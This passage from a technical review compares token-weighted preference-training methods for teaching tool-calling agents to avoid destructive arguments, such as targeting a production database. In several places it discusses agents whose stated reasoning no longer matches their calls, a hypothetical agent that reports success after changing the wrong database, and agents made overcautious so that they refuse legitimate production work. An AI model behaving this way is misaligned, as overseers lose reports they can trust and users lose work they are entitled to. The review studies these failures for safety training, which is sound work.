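In *Focused-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) stay closer to standard DPO and change the weights instead of dividing by length. They had each model write ten programs per problem, along with tests, and used the test results to sort the programs into correct and incorrect. They then chose pairs with a large difference in quality and long identical beginnings and endings. In the Qwen2.5-Coder data, the shared prefix averaged 78 tokens and the shared suffix 34. The part in between averaged 57 tokens in the correct program and 43 in the incorrect one, about a third of the code.

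They counted how often each part appeared in correct and incorrect programs to find out which part decides whether a program works. The phi coefficient in the last column is a correlation between two yes-or-no properties and ranges from −1 to 1.

| Part of the program | Share of correct programs | Share of incorrect programs | Phi coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
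| Shared suffix | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Prefix and chosen middle | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Prefix and rejected middle | 0.01 | 0.56 | −0.61 |

The contrast exists partly because the team selected pairs whose middles separated good programs from bad ones. A second test gives stronger evidence. When the model continued from the prefix and the chosen middle, 90% of its programs passed, compared with 3% when it continued from the prefix and the rejected middle.

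The loss doubles the weight of the middle in both programs and drops the suffix from the rejected program only:

$$\Delta_{\text{focused}} = 2\Big(\sum_{t \in \text{middle}^+} a^+_t - \sum_{t \in \text{middle}^-} a^-_t\Big) + \sum_{t \in \text{suffix}^+} a^+_t$$

The loss has no prefix term because Zhang and colleagues cancel it when they simplify. The cancellation requires the same constant for the chosen and rejected programs. Their final formula meets this condition, but one intermediate formula uses $\beta$ for the chosen program and $\gamma$ for the rejected one.

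Dropping the suffix on one side is riskier for a tool call than the weak correlation suggests. In the staging example, the model gives `true` a probability of 0.6 after `staging` and 0.3 after `production`. If only the chosen suffix is in the loss, nothing offsets the upward push on `true`. If the two contexts share their adjustment, the log-probability of `true` rises by $0.32k$ after `staging`, which is welcome, but also by $0.56k$ after `production`, where `true` erases live data. Masking the suffix on both sides would remove both direct effects.

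The ablations on Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct test the two design choices. The table converts the reported pass rates into solved problems.

| Run | HumanEval+ (164 problems) | MBPP+ (378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 138 | 270 |
| Standard DPO | 140 | 281 |
| Middle × 1, rejected suffix dropped | 143 | 283 |
| Middle × 2, suffix kept on both sides | 142 | 283 |
| Middle × 2, rejected suffix dropped | 144 | 288 |
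| Middle × 3, rejected suffix dropped | 143 | 286 |
| Middle × 5, rejected suffix dropped | 126 | 260 |

The chosen design is ahead on both tests, but it beats the neighbouring settings by only one to five problems, too few to show which choice matters. The only clear result is the collapse at a weight of 5, which left the model worse than before preference training. No run dropped the suffix on both sides, so the study does not test an ordinary suffix mask.

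Results across models are in the same direction. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, the focused loss raised the same Qwen model's average pass rate from 31.2% to 33.9%. The rate was 31.0% with standard DPO and 32.5% with token-level DPO, which keeps equal weights but adds a KL term.

If a call ends right after the dangerous argument, doubling the weight on the middle tokens is the same as doubling $\beta$, so a builder can push harder on the database name without token weights. The extra weight has a different effect only when a suffix remains in the loss.

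### Support for tokens the model is unsure of

TAB-PO, the method of Fodeh and colleagues for JSON records, doesn't need a mask at all. It keeps the full DPO loss and adds a likelihood term for chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_t g_t\,\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})\big]}{\max\big(1, \sum_t g_t\big)}$$

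The gate $g_t$ is 1 if the token's probability is below $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Training treats the gate as a constant, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing the gate. The reference settings in the ablations are $\tau = 0.87$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

In the staging call, the gate would skip `staging`, which has probability 0.90, and nearly all the JSON. It would select the function name, at 0.40, and the value `true`, at 0.60. Averaged over these two tokens, the likelihood term would push up the function name's logit by $0.5 \times 0.60/2 = 0.15$ and the logit of `true` by $0.5 \times 0.40/2 = 0.10$. At the start, DPO pushes the logit of `true` up by 0.10 in the chosen call and down by 0.175 in the rejected one, a net change of −0.075 in whatever the two contexts share. The likelihood term would more than offset this loss and also raise the function name's logit, which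 DPO does not change.

Fodeh and colleagues compared TAB-PO with several methods related to DPO on six models. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest label task in the clinical data and on links between records in the scientific data. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of correct answers the model finds. TI-DPO weights tokens by how strongly the output depends on them.

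| Method | Fine-grained clinical labels | Scientific relations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 74.5 | 50.6 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 51.1 |
| DPO-Positive | 75.6 | 51.0 |
| Token-level DPO | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| TI-DPO | 75.8 | 49.5 |
| TAB-PO | 80.6 | 56.6 |

Across all models and measures, TAB-PO beat the strongest competing method in 39 of 42 comparisons. Of the studies here, this one uses pairs most like tool calls that differ in one argument, so its results deserve the most weight. DPO-Positive also supports the chosen response, but only as a whole, and it scored about the same as DPO, so support for individual uncertain tokens seems to matter.

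The ablations, run on Llama 3.2 3B, also suggest that the likelihood term matters. Changing $\beta$ to 0.25 or 0.75 moved most scores by less than a point. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 increased the fine-grained clinical score from 78.1 to 80.8, while the scientific scores hardly changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, so that the term applied only to very improbable tokens, cut the clinical score to 48.6. Plain DPO, which has no such term, scored 70.7, so removing the term from more probable tokens can't by itself explain the drop. Using three rejected outputs per input instead of one raised the clinical score to 82.6.

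Fodeh and colleagues also tried giving tokens in labels, quoted passages and links more weight than those in punctuation and field names. The fine-grained clinical score rose from 78.1 to 79.6 and the relation score from 46.7 to 47.1. These runs kept the likelihood term, so they show what weighting adds to TAB-PO, not its effect on DPO alone. Shared prefix tokens have equal weights in the two outputs and cancel in the DPO term, so any effect through that term must come from the first differing token onward.

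A further variant divides each weighted log-probability by the sum of its token weights. A token with zero weight then adds nothing to the divisor either, so this variant falls under the last column of the region table.

### Should shared tokens count for more or for less?

Token-weighting methods differ in how they treat content that appears in both responses. OTPO, from 2025, matches tokens in the two responses by similarity, using optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the best overall match between two collections. It gives more weight to tokens with a close counterpart. The idea is that responses on the same subject are easiest to compare where they correspond, while unrelated passages add noise. Ambiguity Awareness Optimization, as *GAW-PO* describes it, instead reduces the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response.

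Both ideas can make sense for ordinary chat responses. For the prefix of a one-argument pair, choosing between them makes no difference as long as the two copies of each token have equal weights. The choice does matter if a method fixes the total weight of a response, because any weight on the prefix then reduces the weight on the database name. It also matters for the suffix, where more weight on `true` would strengthen an update that can lower the probability of a correct value.

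Choosing which tokens to mask by frequency takes less computation than choosing them by similarity. *Masking Frequent Tokens* gives zero weight to a list of about 50 common tokens, such as "the", commas, colons and quotation marks. The list includes every token that makes up more than 0.2% of the response tokens in a sample of 4,000 training pairs. For Llama 3, it covered 36% of the tokens in held-out responses and 47% of the tokens shared by chosen and rejected responses. The method does not divide the loss by the number of remaining tokens.

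On AlpacaEval 2, the mask raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B from 50.4% with DPO to 53.1%. Its advantage depended heavily on the cut-off:

| Tokens masked | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.4 |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.2 |
| About 50 most frequent | 53.1 |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.7 |
| 50 at random | 50.2 |

The random mask is a weak control if it matches only the number of vocabulary entries, because 50 random entries from a large vocabulary cover very little text. The sharp fall on either side of 50 entries is a better reason for caution. The training pairs were the best and worst of five sampled chat answers, so they provide little evidence about near-identical tool calls.

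In a tool call, a frequency mask could remove the wrong tokens. The Llama 3 list contains the digits 1 to 4, so if two calls differ only in an access level of 1 or 4, the mask removes the entire difference. It can also remove the closing quotation mark that makes the shortened folder path dangerous. Recounting frequencies on tool calls could make this worse. In a dataset of only 20-token staging pairs, `staging` makes up 1 in 40 response tokens. This 2.5% share is more than ten times the threshold, so the mask would remove both database names.

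*GAW-PO* derives its weights from gradients instead. Before training, the software calculates how each rejected token's gradient aligns with that of the chosen response, and with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. It takes the larger of the two alignment scores, $s_t$, and sets the weight to

$$w^-_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The result lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A rejected token that resembles useful behaviour gets a lower weight, so training penalises it less. Chosen tokens always have a weight of 1.

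Because only the rejected side changes, the shared prefix no longer cancels. Each prefix token keeps an upward coefficient of $1 - w^-_t$, between 0.27 and 0.73 of the usual one. Suppose the function name has a probability of 0.40 and a rejected-side weight of 0.3, while `production` has the maximum weight, 0.73. The upward push on the function name is $0.42k$, and the push on `staging`, at a probability of 0.90, falls from $k$ to about $0.76k$. For near-identical calls, the method thus acts partly as a likelihood term on the prefix and somewhat weakens the push on the argument.

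The reported tests used about 209,000 general preference pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model. Across 11 benchmarks, the weighted version averaged 42.0, compared with 41.0 for DPO and 41.3 for the best other method. The gap widened when $\beta$ was very small. At $\beta = 0.002$, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the weighted version reached 47.8, higher than DPO scored at any setting.

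Random weights and uniform weights with the same average did worse than the gradient-based ones. A uniform weight on the rejected side also leaves an upward push on the prefix, so in general preference data the choice of tokens must add something beyond that push. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run. In a one-argument pair, however, the builder already knows where the calls differ, and comparing the two token sequences takes a fraction of a second.

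## What can such pairs fail to teach an agent?

A pair that differs only in the database name trains the agent to prefer `staging` to `production` after one prefix. It doesn't directly train the agent to write that prefix, to avoid other names for the live database, or to recognise when production is the right target.

### Harm decided before the argument

Many agents reason in prose before they write a call, and such pairs can leave errors in that reasoning uncorrected. Suppose that, for the staging request, an agent sometimes writes, "The production database must be wiped before the test." If a builder puts this sentence in both responses and changes only the database name in the call, the sentence is part of the shared prefix and cancels out of the DPO loss. Training then teaches the agent to write `staging` after saying it will wipe production. This may prevent the damage, but it makes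 the reasoning a poorer guide to what the agent will do.

If the builder instead copies sound reasoning into both responses, the pair corrects only mistakes that follow sound reasoning. The table uses made-up numbers and assumes that none of this correction carries over to cases where the reasoning is faulty.

| Reasoning before the call | Runs per million | Wrong calls before training | Wrong calls after training |
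|---|---|---|---|
| Names staging | 999,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Says production must be wiped | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

The error rate after sound reasoning falls by a factor of 100, but the total number of wrong calls falls by only 10%. In a real model, some of the training would probably carry over from one context to the other, because the two share most of their text.

Preference training can correct the agent's reasoning directly only if the two responses differ in their reasoning. The first differing token is then in the reasoning and gets the full push $k$, while the database name gets much less. If the agent writes `production` with probability 0.9 after the faulty sentence, the push on that token is only $0.1k$.

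A pair can also fail to teach an agent that both calls use the wrong tool. Suppose the user asks only for a list of tables, and both calls run a migration that deletes them. The chosen call is better because it damages a test copy rather than live data, but neither call was appropriate.

In *MARD*, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict how two drugs interact. The model writes several reasoning steps and a structured final answer. In some of the DPO pairs, they kept the reasoning identical and edited only the final answer, so that the model could not lower the loss through style or length. The average F1 score across seven types of interaction rose from 65.1 to 79.7 during the DPO stage, but the model's reasoning and final answer disagreed in 33.8% to 56.1% of cases. Riyazat and colleagues don't attribute this disagreement to the edited pairs, and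 there may be other causes, but it is what one would expect if training changed the answers more than the reasoning.

The training charts may not reveal such a failure, because the software computes the margin on two supplied responses, whereas in use the agent writes its own text from the start. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Portuguese-language model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one attempt the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The paper attributes this to the model's strong existing tendency to comply and the small dataset. For instance, if training raises the probability of the first word of a refusal from 0.0001 to 0.01, its log-probability rises by 4.6 nats, but the model still begins some other way 99% of the time.

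### When the agent should ask

If the user never says which database to use, the agent should usually ask. Both calls in a one-argument pair contain a guess, so the pair can at best teach the agent to guess more safely.

Teaching the agent to ask requires pairs that differ in more than one argument. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, trained models to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, admitting that they can't help and answering directly. Half of their preference pairs contrasted different kinds of behaviour. After preference training, an 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 70.0% of test cases, up from 49.1%. When no tool was available, it chose to call one anyway in 1.2% of cases, down from 19%.

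Broad contrasts can also make an agent too cautious. When Ross and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on the new examples, the same model's score on a separate test of correct tool calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. With preference training, it was 62.5%. However, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 57.9% to 54.0% even with preference training.

### Other names for the live database

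Suppose the live database has a regional copy called `prod-eu`, which holds real customer data. Whether training against `production` also protects `prod-eu` depends partly on the context. The table treats each name as one token and shows what happens if training raises the logit of `staging` by 1, lowers the logit of `production` by 1 and leaves all others unchanged.

| Context | `staging` | `production` | `prod-eu` |
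|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, before | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary request, after | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Reasoning points to live data, before | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning points to live data, after | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

In the ordinary context, `prod-eu` loses probability because `staging` gains so much. When the agent's reasoning already points to live data, much of the probability that `production` loses moves to `prod-eu`, the other live database.

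Training can also change a real model's hidden states, which may make `prod-eu` less likely too if its token vector resembles that of `production`. Similarly, if both names begin with the token `prod`, training against one directly makes the first token of the other less likely. That training would also make `prod-clone` less likely, which might be a harmless copy for tests.

The live server's numerical address may share no tokens with `production`. The agent can identify them as the same machine only from information in the prompt, such as a configuration file. The training carries over to the address only if the model uses that information when it predicts the argument, and pairs that always contain the same two names do little to train it to do so.

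One remedy is to add more rejected values. When Fodeh and colleagues used three rejected outputs per input instead of one on JSON records, F1 rose by an average of 3.12 points on the clinical data but only 0.55 on the scientific data. A list of dangerous database names will also miss any server the company adds later.

Varying the names may generalise better. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) writes the same decision in several formats and renames tools consistently in the prompt and the calls, so that preference training acts on the decision rather than its wording. A builder could treat database names the same way, describing `db-7` as live and `db-3` as a test copy in one pair's prompt, then swapping the descriptions in another. Neither name would then be right in every pair, so the model would have to use the descriptions to predict the right one.

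### Legitimate requests for production

If every pair in a dataset has `staging` as the chosen value, a model can lower the loss by following the user's request or by avoiding `production` altogether.

The simplified model with frozen hidden states shows how far the avoidance can spread. Let $h_s$ be the hidden state just before the database name when the user asks for staging, and $h_p$ the hidden state there when the user asks for production. Suppose they have the same length and a cosine similarity of $\rho$. If we ignore updates from other positions, pairs that add $M$ nats to the log-odds of `staging` against `production` when the user asks for staging also add $\rho M$ nats when the user asks for production.

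With $\rho = 0.8$ and $M = 10$, training shifts the log-odds for the second request by 8 nats toward `staging`. If the agent originally gave `production` a probability of 0.90 and `staging` 0.02 on that request, the log-odds of `staging` over `production` move from −3.81 to +4.19. `staging` is then 66 times as likely as `production`, although the user explicitly asked for production. The agent would no longer do legitimate work on the live system, and might report success after changing the wrong database.

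The opposing pairs described earlier, in which the user asks for production and the chosen call names it, counter this. If the dataset gives both kinds of pair equal weight, the change in log-odds for any request with hidden state $h$ is at first proportional to

$$\langle h,\; h_s - h_p \rangle$$

With one-sided pairs, the push towards `staging` on a new request is proportional to $\langle h, h_s \rangle$, which is positive for any request that resembles the training prompts. Subtracting $h_p$ leaves only what distinguishes the two training requests, so a new request moves towards `staging` or `production` depending on which of them it resembles more. The subtraction also slows learning. With $\rho = 0.8$, only a fifth of the push from the staging pairs remains, so a margin of 10 nats takes five times as much accumulated push.

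An opposing pair must not reward deleting live tables, so `drop_existing` should be `false` in both of its calls. But if that field comes before `database`, and every staging pair has `true` while every production pair has `false`, the model can predict the database from the flag and ignore the request. Adding staging pairs with `false` makes the flag a less reliable clue. Some prompts should also mention both databases, such as a request to copy the structure of production and test it on staging. Otherwise the model might learn to repeat whichever name appears in the prompt.

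The closest published analogue is the drug work. If drug A acts on drug B, the correct direction label flips when the prompt lists the drugs in the opposite order. Riyazat and colleagues trained on both orders and included DPO pairs whose rejected answer had the wrong direction. Without those pairs, consistency between the two orders was 5.0 percentage points lower. But most of the gain came from earlier supervised training, which raised consistency from 38.9% to 87.1%. The result supports training on both versions of a prompt, but is weaker evidence of how much opposing preference pairs add.

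### How different should the two responses be?

A difference that matters little for the task can still have a strong effect on training. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much useful difference a pair contains relative to its total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is a separate reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if a few changes make one response much better than the other.

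Huang and Goyal built datasets of chat responses from 60,000 prompts. Some datasets paired responses from the same model, and others paired responses from different models. They then trained three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with DPO. A dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain in win rate on AlpacaEval. Edit distance alone correlated at −0.51, so datasets with more similar responses tended to give better results.

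There is also evidence that broad differences between chosen and rejected responses teach unwanted habits. In one experiment, one model always supplied the chosen response and another the rejected one. The chosen responses contained more emojis, and the trained model's output reflected such differences in style.

Similarity is not enough, however. Huang and Goyal sampled several responses to each prompt from Llama 2 and compared different ways of pairing them:

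| How they selected the pairs | Win rate after training (%) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.6 |
| Largest difference in reward | 22.4 |
| Highest DCRM | 22.4 |
| Most similar responses, ignoring reward | 14.8 |

Choosing only the most similar responses also removed the useful differences. DCRM did no better here than choosing by reward alone, but it helped in other settings. With responses sampled from Mistral, for example, it raised a Llama 3.2 model's win rate from 19.4% to 21.7%.

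If the staging pair had the Llama 2 dataset's average reward difference of 0.028, its DCRM would be about 0.0012, roughly 27 times the dataset's average DCRM. This estimate ignores the suffix and uses the earlier probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02. But a reward model trained on chat may give two well-formed tool calls almost the same score, which would bring the DCRM close to zero. When the calls differ in a dangerous argument, the builder's knowledge of the consequences is a better guide to the reward difference than that model's scores.

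One-argument pairs also fall far outside the range that Huang and Goyal tested. Even after they selected pairs by DCRM, the responses in their Llama datasets were on average at least 339 edits apart, and the benefit levelled off among the highest-scoring datasets. Their results support removing irrelevant differences, but they don't show that a single differing token is best. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports slower learning from pairs with small differences in score, which is a separate problem because a one-argument pair can differ very little in text but greatly in quality.

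### Whole actions from a shared state

Methods for training agents often start both responses from the same state and let them differ from the first word. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to train an agent for simulated household tasks. When the agent does something unsafe, the software returns to the step that caused the problem. A second model gives the agent a hint, and the agent proposes a safer action. The hint is then removed, and the two actions become a preference pair with the same prompt.

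Each response contains a one-sentence reason and an action. In one example, an agent has to clean a running electric fan. In the rejected response, the agent says the wet paper towel will remove the dust, then wipes the fan. In the chosen response, it says the fan needs to be turned off, then turns it off. The faulty reason comes after the shared prefix, so DPO can train the agent against it directly. But the loss also reflects incidental differences in wording, which a one-argument pair avoids.

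Lee and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 475 pairs and tested it on 32 tasks:

| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 19 | 7 |
| DPO on complete attempts | 21 | 0 |
| Imitation, then DPO on shared-state pairs | 19 | 9 |

The responses in the complete-attempt pairs came from different runs and could differ at many steps. Training on these pairs worked poorly, which suggests that it matters where the two responses diverge. The full method beat imitation by only two tasks in a single training run, and Lee and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each method on the same 32 tasks. On 138 tasks with unfamiliar target objects, the full method completed 46.9% safely, compared with 43.4% for imitation and 4.8% without training. The safe behaviour therefore carried over to new objects, though imitation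 alone produced most of the gain.

In another experiment, the lesson depended strongly on the shared context. When Lee and colleagues left the hint in the training prompts but removed it at test time, the rate of safe completion fell from 28.1% to 13.8%. With imitation alone, it fell from 21.9% to zero. One-argument pairs could have the same weakness. If the shared prefix contains a warning or careful reasoning that the agent doesn't normally write, the agent may learn to choose `staging` only after such text.

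Even a shared-state pair has to start early enough to show why the action is unsafe. In 390 of 743 candidate pairs, the reason was clear only from an earlier action or state. Some dangers also come from a missing step, which changing one argument cannot add. In the migration example, such a change could not teach the agent to make a backup first. Of the ten test runs in which the trained agent finished its task unsafely, nine left a hazard in place at the end, such as an appliance that should have been switched off.

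Chen and Yuille also compare whole actions from one state. At each step of an expert demonstration, they sample four actions from the agent being trained. The rejected action is the most probable one that differs from the expert's decision, so a pair may differ in the tool, in one argument or in several. In a customer-service test, a 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded 41.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% after imitation alone. Their loss includes an imitation term, which also trains any text the two actions share.

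### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on tool calls that differ only in a dangerous argument and then measured how often it used that argument. Ross and colleagues come closest. In half of their preference pairs, the chosen response is a correct tool call. They made the rejected response by removing required arguments, changing arguments to incorrect values, or leaving out some calls when there were several. They added these pairs to preserve the models' ability to call tools. They did not test the changed values separately, and those values were wrong rather than dangerous.

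Fodeh and colleagues leave tool calls to future work, so the expected benefit for dangerous arguments is still an inference from the experiments on secure code and JSON records. An insecure line of code is rarely the right choice, so a model loses little by learning to avoid it everywhere. But in the JSON records, a label that is wrong for one clinical message is right for another, so a model has to learn when to use it. The value `production` is more like the label, because an agent needs to write it for some of its work.
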